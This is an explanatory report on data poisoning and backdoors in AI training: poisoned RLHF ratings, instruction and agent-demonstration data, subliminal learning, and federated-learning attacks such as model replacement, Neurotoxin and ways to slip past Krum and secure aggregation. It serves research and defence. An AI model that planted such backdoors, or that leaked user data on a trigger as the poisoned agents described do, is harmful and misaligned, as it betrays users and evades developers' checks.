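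Wikipedia is one place where the claims could spread. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link doesn't bring the article's text into a training set, but an editor who trusts the article may paraphrase its claim on a page that hardly any trainer would block.

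## What can paid annotators and data vendors slip into fine-tuning data?

Unlike a stranger who posts text on the web, a paid contributor gives data directly to a trainer who requested it and intends to use most of it.

Companies hire contractors, often through labelling platforms, to write example answers or to choose the better of two answers from a model. Vendors and brokers sell finished datasets. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists three ways to build a set of instructions and answers: merging existing datasets, having a language model write the examples, and curating them by hand. Merged sets can have many authors. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that FLAN-PaLM was trained on more than a thousand open datasets, and that OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts customers typed into its website.

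One contributor can supply a much larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pretraining set. A public set of safety ratings from Anthropic contains about 42,500 comparisons, and one full-time worker producing 100 comparisons a day would make 25,000 in a year, more than half the total. Someone who publishes 1,000 words on the web every day for a year adds about 0.0002% to the 195 billion words in the largest dataset of Souly and colleagues. Large developers' fine-tuning sets can be much bigger than Anthropic's ratings, but a company that adapts an existing model may use only a few thousand examples.

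### How a model learns from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to adjust a chatbot. It usually starts from a model already trained to imitate example answers.

1. **Ratings.** The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.
2. **Reward model.** The trainer uses these choices to train a second model, which gives any answer a score r. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function used earlier. A lead of two points means an 88% predicted chance that an annotator would choose that answer.
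3. **Policy.** The chatbot, called the policy at this stage, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and training raises the average of r − β × KL. KL measures how far the chatbot's answers have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

No person rates the answers that the policy writes.

### Poisoned ratings

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider an annotator who writes prompts asking for something harmful, adds a trigger, and then rates the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator wants the trained chatbot to answer any harmful request that contains the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding a trigger to some of the prompts in Anthropic's safety ratings and swapping the preferred and rejected answers for those prompts.

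The table gives results for a reward model with seven billion weights. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the safer answer gets the higher score.

| Poison rate | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

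With 212 poisoned comparisons, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in most triggered pairs and was no less accurate on ordinary prompts. But the backdoor didn't appear in the finished chatbot until about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times as many. This was true of chatbots with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Rando and Tramèr think an attacker might find it impractical to poison that share.

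The chatbot is hard to poison partly because the attacker can't write or rate its answers. It gets a high score for harmful text only if it happens to produce some. If it does so on one triggered prompt in a hundred, one pass through the data gives it about two chances to learn the behavior with 212 triggered prompts and about 21 with 2,130.

The drift penalty also matters. If training ran until the objective stopped improving, the odds of a harmful answer over a safe one would be

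(odds in the starting model) × exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is the harmful answer's lead in the reward model. For a starting chance of 1%, a lead of 2β raises the chance to only 7%, while a lead of 6β raises it to 80%. A reward model that narrowly prefers harmful answers therefore looks badly corrupted in the table but barely changes the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr found that the lead grew with the poison rate. They suggest another reason for the resistance, which is that RLHF has to tolerate noisy labels because honest annotators often disagree.

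A poison rate of 3%, rather than 5%, was enough when policy training made two passes through the data or when the attacker targeted a single topic. The experiment assumed that one annotator both wrote and rated each prompt, that nobody checked the ratings, and that the trainer reused the same prompts to train the policy.

Some trainers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the annotators' comparisons. The poison can then work without the policy first producing harmful text. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a harmful backdoor through DPO. That is a tenth of Rando and Tramèr's figure and fits the explanation above, though the two experiments may differ in other ways. Other trainers replace human ratings with rules, such as a program that checks whether a maths answer is correct.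 *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that annotators then have no ratings to corrupt.

Many annotators also have less power than Rando and Tramèr assumed. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker can change only which of two given answers is marked as better. This attacker can't insert a trigger into the prompts, so the trigger has to be a feature the prompts already contain.

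### Poisoned example answers

A model trained on example answers learns to imitate them directly, and a dishonest writer controls every word of the answers they supply. Wan and colleagues tested a poisoning attack of this kind in 2023 on models with 0.77 billion to 11 billion weights. They tried to make the models judge any text containing a trigger, a person's name, as positive. The training data came from ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each, and they added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to five of them.

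The poisoning also affected tasks that weren't in the training data. On 13 such tasks, models with three billion and 11 billion weights misclassified nearly 100% of negative texts that contained the name, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, the three-billion-weight model made this mistake more than twice as often as the smallest model. Wan and colleagues also found that poisoned examples could work even when they were correctly labelled. Those examples tended to be only slightly positive, so the name was an easier clue to the label than the rest of the text.

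In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) study an attack that needs no trigger and makes a model mention something the attacker chose, such as a particular country, whenever it performs one kind of task. They fine-tuned 12 newer models, with two billion to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmless examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples. In the main experiment, the targeted task was writing a poem from a title.

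They varied what the poem had to mention and how often, which gave 16 versions of the attack. The average success rate was 38.8%. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. On other tasks, the models mentioned the attacker's subject in 0.47% of answers on average. Scores on standard tests differed from those of the original models by about one percentage point. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, larger models weren't reliably easier to poison.

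Repeating a fixed keyword within each poisoned poem raised the average success rate from 26.0% with one mention to 57.7% with five. In another version, any year from a list of 56 counted as the keyword. The ten poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, so they had learned a rule instead of copying the examples. Poems rarely mention a year by chance, which makes this result easier to interpret than the ones for animals. Two story-writing tasks were harder to poison, with average success rates of 22.0% and 12.3%.

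The fine-tuning method also mattered. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1, the smallest setting, trains only 8,192. Sun and colleagues report an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to the poison having more influence when fewer weights are trained. But they used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which probably explains part of the difference.

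### Demonstrations for agents

An agent learns from records of what an earlier agent saw and did at each step of a task. Developers may buy these records, download them, or have a strong "teacher" model produce them by working through websites and software. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned such records so that the trigger made the trained agent send a user's private information to the attacker. These are their results for supplied data, with a model of seven billion weights:

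| Task | Poisoned examples | Approximate share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, 4,000 examples | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service, 4,000 examples | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Customer service, 4,000 examples | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Web browsing, 45,000 examples | 225 | 0.5% | above 0% |
| Web browsing, 45,000 examples | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

With twenty more poisoned examples, the customer-service attack went from almost never working to almost always working. Each attack therefore has its own threshold, and a trainer can't assume that halving the number of poisoned examples would halve the harm. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

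An outsider can also poison the records without touching the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and in a software tool that the teacher used. The teacher followed them, and its actions became training examples for a smaller agent. With 200 poisoned examples in the customer-service data, the smaller agent followed the same instructions in every test, up from 17% before fine-tuning. With 1,242 in the web data, the rate rose from 41% to 91.7%. The experiment shows that an honest vendor can deliver poisoned data, but not how many websites a real attacker would need, because the researchers placed the instructions where the teacher would find them.

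Later training with rule-based rewards didn't repair the agent. After three passes over 200 clean customer-service tasks, its task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate had fallen only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended on whether the agent completed the task, and an agent can complete a task while also leaking the user's data. Replacing annotators with rules therefore removes one opportunity for poisoning but doesn't clean up an already poisoned model.

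### Text written by another model

Many vendors now sell model-written text, and a model trained on that text may pick up the biases of the model that wrote it. Sun and colleagues cite work in which as few as 25 poisoned examples planted a bias in a teacher model, and the bias grew stronger in a student model trained on the teacher's answers. Attackers can also poison written-out reasoning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the reasoning examples raised attack success on a chosen task from 0% to over 80%.

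In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preference from training data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the setup described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model is told to love a particular animal and then continues lists of numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers, so a person reading the remaining lists would find nothing about animals to remove. A student model fine-tuned on those lists, without ever seeing the instruction, may start to name that animal as its favourite. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in GPT-4o, models from the GPT-4.1 family and Qwen2.5-7B.

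The effect was strongest when the teacher and student started from the same base model. When Qwen trained on numbers from GPT-4o, it almost disappeared. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the preference. If J describes how each weight affects the output for some input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and Δ is

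Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's other habits. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the calculation no longer guarantees this. The teacher in these experiments got its preference from an instruction instead of a change in its weights, so the argument applies only as far as the two have similar effects.

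Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning and depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

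In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with low-rank LoRA, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They trained students on 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher model that preferred cats. The fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while the student trained with rank-1 LoRA did so 87% of the time. More data strengthened the effect, but full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than low-rank LoRA to produce it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a bias can also transfer without LoRA when researchers implant it in the teacher more directly. Full fine-tuning therefore makes the effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

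A shared starting model may not always be necessary either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed preferences between model families through ordinary-looking answers, even after filtering and rewriting. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigation found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which human readers and language models could often identify. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so clean data did dilute it.

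Most of these experiments transferred a liking for an animal, a person or a country, which is much simpler than a hidden plan. The risk from number-like data is greatest when a vendor generates it with the same base model that the customer will fine-tune. The customer can avoid that match by asking which model the vendor used.

### What quality checks catch

Annotation projects commonly give the same item to several workers, mix in hidden test questions with known answers, and track each worker's accuracy. These checks work well against people who click at random to get paid.

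Having several workers label each item also limits sabotage. If 5% of workers are dishonest and three random workers rate each item, dishonest workers form a majority on only 0.7% of items. The protection is weaker where honest people often disagree. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference ratings are noisy because the task is difficult, experts are scarce and annotators differ systematically. If honest raters make the wrong choice a quarter of the time, replacing one of the three with a saboteur raises the chance of a wrong majority from 16% to 44%. Three ratings per item also cost three times as much as one.

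Rando and Tramèr mention a cheaper precaution, which is to have one person write a prompt and another rate the answers. The attacker's triggered prompts would then usually go to honest raters. This doesn't help with example answers, because two people asked for a poem will write different poems. A reviewer has no reason to reject one poem that mentions a year, and might notice the pattern only after seeing all ten.

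Hidden test questions, like a held-out test set, are unlikely to contain the trigger, so an attacker who misrates only triggered prompts will have an excellent record. At 100 comparisons a day, he could produce the 212 that corrupted the reward model in about two days. The 2,130 needed to affect the chatbot would be less than 9% of a year's output. Ten poisoned poems would take even less time. A patient insider can therefore do honest work for months and add the poison gradually.

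Someone inside the vendor can poison the data more easily, because he can alter the finished dataset after the checks. The customer can inspect a sample or run filtering software, but *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that most of the filters tested caught none of 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 harmless ones.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an annotator or data vendor poisoning a commercial model's fine-tuning data. The attacks described above were experiments by researchers on data they controlled. The absence of known cases is somewhat reassuring, since contractors have had access to such data for years. But a backdoor could go unnoticed, and a vendor that discovered one might not disclose it.

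## How can one dishonest participant corrupt a jointly trained model?

Participants in federated learning send model updates, so a dishonest one can choose the weight changes directly. Annotators and vendors, by contrast, can influence a model only through the examples it learns from.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging. A central server coordinates the participants, or clients, in rounds:

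1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client returns its new weights, or just the changes, which together make up its update.
4. The server averages the results, giving more influence to clients with more data, and starts the next round.

The new shared model is

G_new = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Lₖ

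where Lₖ is client k's model after local training, nₖ is its number of examples, and n is the total for the round. Here is an invented round for one weight, which starts at 0.50:

| Client | Examples | Weight after local training | Share of the average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.09 |
| B | 300 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.21 |
| C | 600 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.30 |

The new shared weight is 0.60. The server never sees the clients' examples, so it also has to trust the example counts that clients report. If client A claimed to have 900 examples, its share would rise to 50%.

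### Who trains this way

There are reasons besides privacy to leave data where they are. Banks and hospitals may face legal limits on sharing records, and some datasets are too large to move easily. McMahan and colleagues present their method as a form of data minimisation, since the server receives only the information needed to improve the model.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists three commercial uses of joint training: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. Researchers have since extended joint training to large language models. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that fine-tune a shared model without a central server, by exchanging small trainable additions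 to the model with their neighbours in a network.

Other projects pool computers instead of private data. According to a press release from 0G Labs (2026), 70 contributors trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model, on the Bittensor network. 0G Labs was promoting its own decentralised run, which it says produced a 107-billion-weight model in July 2025. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of such projects, describes a June 2026 run in which Pluralis trained an eight-billion-weight model on thousands of graphics processors, some in gaming machines.

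### Poisoned data and crafted updates

A dishonest client can mislabel its own data and run the training software without breaking into it, but this limits what the client can send. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A client that writes its own update could send a gradient of a million.

Averaging weakens an update made from poisoned data. With ten equal clients, the update counts for one-tenth of the result, and later honest updates may undo it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that poisoning only the data worked very slowly, and only if the server selected the attacker often. They therefore had the attacker craft the update directly.

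### Replacing the shared model

Their attack, model replacement, cancels out the averaging. Suppose the server averages the updates of m clients with equal amounts of data:

G_new = G + (1/m) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

The attacker has privately trained a model X, which does the normal job but contains a backdoor. To make G_new equal X, the attacker has to submit

L_attacker = G + m(X − G) − Σ_honest (Lᵢ − G)

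The attacker doesn't know the last term, but towards the end of training the honest updates mostly cancel out, so it can drop that term. That leaves the attacker's ordinary update, X − G, multiplied by m.

Take ten clients and a shared weight of 0.50. The attacker wants 0.90, and the nine honest updates add up to 0.02.

| Attacker's update | Sum of all ten updates | Average | New shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
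| 0.40 (unscaled) | 0.42 | 0.042 | 0.542 |
| 4.00 (scaled tenfold) | 4.02 | 0.402 | 0.902 |

If the attacker does this for every weight, the shared model becomes almost identical to X. The attacker needs a larger scaling factor when the server moves only part of the way towards the average. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiment, the server moved a tenth of the way towards the average of ten updates, so the attacker had to scale by 100.

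That experiment divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. A second experiment used a word predictor trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. Its backdoor made the model suggest the attacker's chosen word after a chosen sentence opening. Both triggers can occur naturally, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the model's input later.

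In both experiments, one crafted update in one round raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task. Poisoned data alone failed in the same test. When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling eight of about 80,000 Reddit users was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many users to get the same effect. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results section gives 2.5% of users, which would be about 2,000.

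The image experiment favoured the attacker, because no honest client had pictures with the backdoor feature. A greatly enlarged update is also easy to notice, and a server that limits the size of updates would shrink it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

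### Attacks split among several clients

Colluding clients can avoid sending one huge update. If five of the ten clients work together, each has to scale its update only twofold.

Attackers can also divide the trigger among themselves. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) split a visible pattern into four pieces and gave one to each of four attackers to train with. The complete pattern never appeared in anyone's training data, yet it activated the backdoor more reliably than any single piece did. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate was still 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% when one attacker had used the whole pattern. The two attacks altered nearly the same total number of pixels, so a larger trigger doesn't explain the difference. Both attacks scaled their updates by 100, so splitting the trigger did not make these updates small.

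### Clients whose data differ

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that doesn't need enlarged updates. The attacker trains one backdoored model, X, in advance and gives it to all the compromised clients. Whenever the server selects one of these clients, the client sends 90–100% of the difference between X and the current shared model.

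These malicious updates all push the model towards the same point, while honest updates point in different directions when clients have different data. If 100 honest updates of equal length pointed in random directions, their sum would be only about ten times as long as one update. Ten malicious updates of the same length as each honest one, all pointing the same way, would have a sum just as long.

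Lai and colleagues also derive a minimum number of compromised clients from the angles between updates. Their formula is unreliable when the honest updates are widely scattered, because it replaces cos β with 1 − β²/2, which reaches zero at 81° instead of 90°. If every honest update were at 81° in their worst case, the formula would give a minimum of zero compromised clients, while the exact cosine gives about 14% of the total.

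Their two simulations are more informative. One had 5,600 clients classifying the sentiment of tweets, and the other had 3,400 classifying handwritten characters. With 1% of clients compromised, the average attack success rate was 83.3% when clients' data differed most and 79.9% when they differed least. Differences in clients' data therefore helped the attacker, but much less than one might expect from the argument about directions.

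Each client had its own test data, and the attack's success varied widely around the average. For handwriting, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time on the most affected 1% of honest clients and 31.6% of the time on the least affected half. Lai and colleagues ranked clients partly by the attack's success, so some of this gap is inevitable. But the most affected clients also had a mix of labels closer to the attacker's. With only 0.5% of clients compromised, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 15% of honest clients, despite aggregation rules designed to resist attacks.

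### How long the backdoor lasts

When the attacker stops taking part, honest updates start to overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted near the end of training lasted much longer than those planted early, which disappeared quickly because honest clients were still making large changes in common directions. Even a weak late backdoor in the word predictor, triggered by a common phrase, worked for more than 20 rounds.

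In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) made backdoors last longer by choosing which weights to change. A small fraction of the weights accounts for most of the change in an honest update. The attacker identifies those weights from the previous round's shared update and puts the backdoor in the others. These other weights resemble the trigger weight in the earlier logistic example, which clean data never moved.

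Zhang and colleagues had an attacker take part in at least 40 rounds of training a word predictor on Reddit posts, with a limit on the size of each update. An ordinary backdoor then fell below 50% accuracy after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

Lai and colleagues report a fall of only 1% over 40 rounds for their own attack, compared with 40% for model replacement. But their compromised clients contribute whenever the server selects them, so the result may not show how much of the backdoor would survive if they stopped contributing.

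### Secure aggregation hides the attacker

A server could look for unusual updates, but the updates can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one weight per word, where the weights that change show exactly which words someone typed. Secure aggregation, the cryptographic masking mentioned earlier, hides individual updates by letting the server learn only their sum.

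In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum. Suppose A and B agree on 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 5:

| Client | True update | Mask | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4.1 |
| B | −0.1 | −7 + 5 = −2 | −2.1 |
| C (attacker) | 4.0 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 2.0 |
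| Sum | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The server can detect that the total is large but not who caused it, and in this example the attacker's masked number is the smallest. Real systems draw masks from a much larger range, so the masked numbers reveal nothing. The server can discard the whole round, but that also discards the honest participants' work, and the server still can't exclude the attacker from the next round.

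In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that a server using secure aggregation can't detect a bad update unless the cryptographic protocol itself includes a check, which they called a difficult open problem. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) also describes detection as particularly challenging with secure aggregation. Detection is still imperfect without it, because honest people with unusual data also send unusual updates.

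### Why a billion phones are harder to attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most experiments give the attacker control of far too many clients. Some studies assume the attacker compromises 25% of clients, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. Shejwalkar's team estimates that a realistic attacker could poison the data on at most 0.1% of clients, or craft updates on at most 0.01%. The second limit is lower because crafting updates requires breaking into each device. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at the team's estimate of $25 per device, before paying engineers to keep the malicious software working.

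The server also picks only a few clients per round. If it chose 100 at random from a billion, of which 100,000 were compromised, about one round in a hundred would include a compromised client. One selection is enough for model replacement, but a backdoor that fades in 11 rounds would be active only about a tenth of the time.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy at these levels of compromise. These are the model's accuracies with plain averaging:

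| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They call plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence, which seems generous for a loss of ten percentage points. Simple defences reduced the loss to under one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised. The experiments did not include backdoors, though the argument about the cost of controlling phones does apply to them. Their limit for crafted updates is also a tenth of Lai and colleagues' lowest level of compromise (0.1%).

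Selecting clients at random also hinders the defender. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) argues that detectors tracking each client's behaviour over time fail when clients take part only occasionally.

When only a few organisations train a model together, there are fewer honest participants to outweigh a dishonest one. The server usually selects all of them every round, so one dishonest hospital among ten makes up 10% of the participants each time. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professionally maintained software to prevent most attacks in this setting, but they did not test this. Their argument also doesn't cover a dishonest employee with access to the hospital's training software.

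### Training over the internet

Volunteer training doesn't have a billion clients, and it often lacks contracts between organisations that know each other. One dishonest contributor among the 70 who trained Covenant-72B would be 1.4% of contributors, which is 140 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for crafted updates.

Participants can also divide up the model itself, which federated averaging doesn't cover. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts data parallelism, in which every participant holds the whole model and trains on different data, with pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers. Pipeline parallelism suits models too large for one volunteer's machine, but it lets a dishonest participant corrupt the intermediate results that pass from one group of layers to the next, even without access to the dataset.

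*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant who controls one intermediate stage can plant a backdoor in a language model. The attack still succeeded in 60% of cases after safety training on the finished model.

One dishonest participant can also corrupt models trained without a central server. In Biswas and colleagues' experiments, one poisoned participant made its neighbours' models refuse prompts containing a secret trigger, even though the neighbours never trained on poisoned examples themselves. The attack's average success rate among those neighbours was 48–63%. Filtering incoming updates cut it to at most 2.2%.

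These attacks took place in experiments. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) reports a few test deployments of decentralised reinforcement learning but, to the researchers' knowledge, no active system that paid its participants. Payment would give strangers a reason to join and to cheat.

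## Can robust averaging protect joint training from dishonest participants?

The server in joint training combines the participants' updates with an aggregation rule, which in federated averaging is a weighted mean. A robust rule is meant to limit what Byzantine participants can do. These are participants that may send anything, whether out of malice or because of a fault.

### One bad number among five

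Suppose four honest participants propose changing a weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a fifth can send any number it likes.

| The fifth participant sends | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 499 | 100 | 0.3 |
| −501 | −100 | 0.2 |

The attacker can produce any mean M by sending 5M − 1. The median always stays between 0.2 and 0.3, because at least two honest numbers are 0.2 or lower and at least two are 0.3 or higher.

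Giving participants different weights in the average doesn't help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one Byzantine participant can control any weighted sum in which it has a nonzero weight. If each participant i sends Vᵢ with weight λᵢ, participant n can make the sum equal any chosen U by sending (U − Σ λᵢVᵢ)/λₙ, where Σ covers everyone else. Model replacement uses the same calculation.

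### Five robust rules

In this table, xᵢ is the update from participant i, n is the number of participants and f is the number of Byzantine ones.

| Rule | What the server computes | What the protection assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | For each weight k, the median of x₁ₖ, …, xₙₖ | An honest majority with similar data |
| Trimmed mean | For each weight, the mean after removing the highest and lowest fraction β of the values | At most a fraction β are Byzantine; similar data |
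| Krum | The update with the smallest score s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours | n ≥ 2f + 3; similar data; honest updates not too noisy |
| Clipping with noise | The mean of xᵢ × min(1, C/‖xᵢ‖), plus random noise | Few attackers; useful updates fit within length C |
| FLTrust | Σ Tᵢ (‖x₀‖/‖xᵢ‖) xᵢ ÷ Σ Tᵢ, where Tᵢ = max(0, cos(xᵢ, x₀)) | The server's own data are clean and representative |

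Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy the median and the trimmed mean preserve. They assume that every participant holds N examples drawn from the same source, and that honest gradients rarely take extreme values. Leaving out constants and the effect of the number of weights, the error of a model trained with the trimmed mean is about

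(1/√N) × (f/n + 1/√n)

A participant training alone would have an error of about 1/√N. With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so joining cuts the error by four-fifths even under the worst attack. With 10,000 participants and the same share Byzantine, the bracket is still 0.11, because recruiting more people shrinks the ordinary sampling error but not the attacker's part. Yin and colleagues show that no rule can improve on this rate when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), a condition that neural network losses don't meet.

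According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules can be √d times the best achievable error, where d is the number of weights. For a million weights, that factor is 1,000.

Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates instead of single weights. Its proof requires the true gradient to be longer than the typical error in one honest update times a factor that depends on the number of participants and how many are Byzantine. With ten participants, two of them Byzantine, the factor is 6. This condition is hardest to meet late in training because gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, although larger batches help by making honest updates less noisy.

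Clipping only limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round. In the earlier example of model replacement, clipping updates to a length of 0.40 would undo the attacker's scaling, and the shared weight would rise to 0.542 instead of 0.902. The noise is meant to mask what remains of the attack, but it also disrupts learning from honest participants.

In FLTrust, the server computes its own update x₀ on a small trusted dataset. It rescales every participant's update to the length of x₀, then gives full weight to updates that point the same way as x₀ and none to those at 90 degrees or more from it. The method doesn't require a majority of participants to be honest, but someone has to collect and check the trusted data.

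Most of these rules need to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation. In RoFL, which Raynal and Troncoso describe in a paper discussed below, participants attach a cryptographic proof that the norm of their hidden update is within a set limit.

### One round of Krum by hand

In this example, participants A to D are honest and E is the attacker. With five participants, of whom at most one is Byzantine, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours.

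| Participant | Update | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 1 (to B), 4 (to C) | 5 |
| B | (3, 2) | 1 (to A), 2 (to D) | 3 |
| C | (2, 4) | 4 (to A), 5 (to B) | 9 |
| D | (4, 3) | 2 (to B), 5 (to A) | 7 |
| E | (−10, −10) | 288 (to A), 313 (to B) | 601 |

Krum selects B's update, (3, 2), which is much closer to the average of the honest updates, (2.75, 2.75), than the plain average of all five is, at (0.2, 0.2).

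If E sends (2.5, 1.5) instead, its squared distance to both A and B is 0.5, so it scores 1. A and B now score 1.5 each, D scores 6.5 and C still scores 9. Krum chooses the attacker's update, whose second value is lower than any that an honest participant sent. Krum also discards all the other updates, so they don't weaken the attack.

Among the honest participants, C has the worst score in both rounds. If C is a children's hospital and the others mainly treat adults, its update is unusual for a good reason, and it may be the one the others would learn the most from.

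### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Robust rules work well against crude attacks. In *AUROR* (2016), Shen, Tople and Saxena had dishonest users mislabel their data to make a shared model read one handwritten digit as another. With 10% of users dishonest, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time. Their defence, AUROR, splits users' submitted values for each feature into two clusters and treats the feature as a sign of poisoning if the clusters' centres are far apart. It then groups users by all such features and marks the smaller group as suspicious. When malicious users made up 10–30% of the total, AUROR found all of them, and removing them left a model at most 3% less accurate than one trained without an attack.

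Unlike the attackers in that experiment, the dishonest participants in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) try to resemble the honest users. They all submit the same update, in which every weight differs from the average by a modest number of standard deviations. They don't need to see anyone else's update, because they can estimate the average and standard deviation from their own data.

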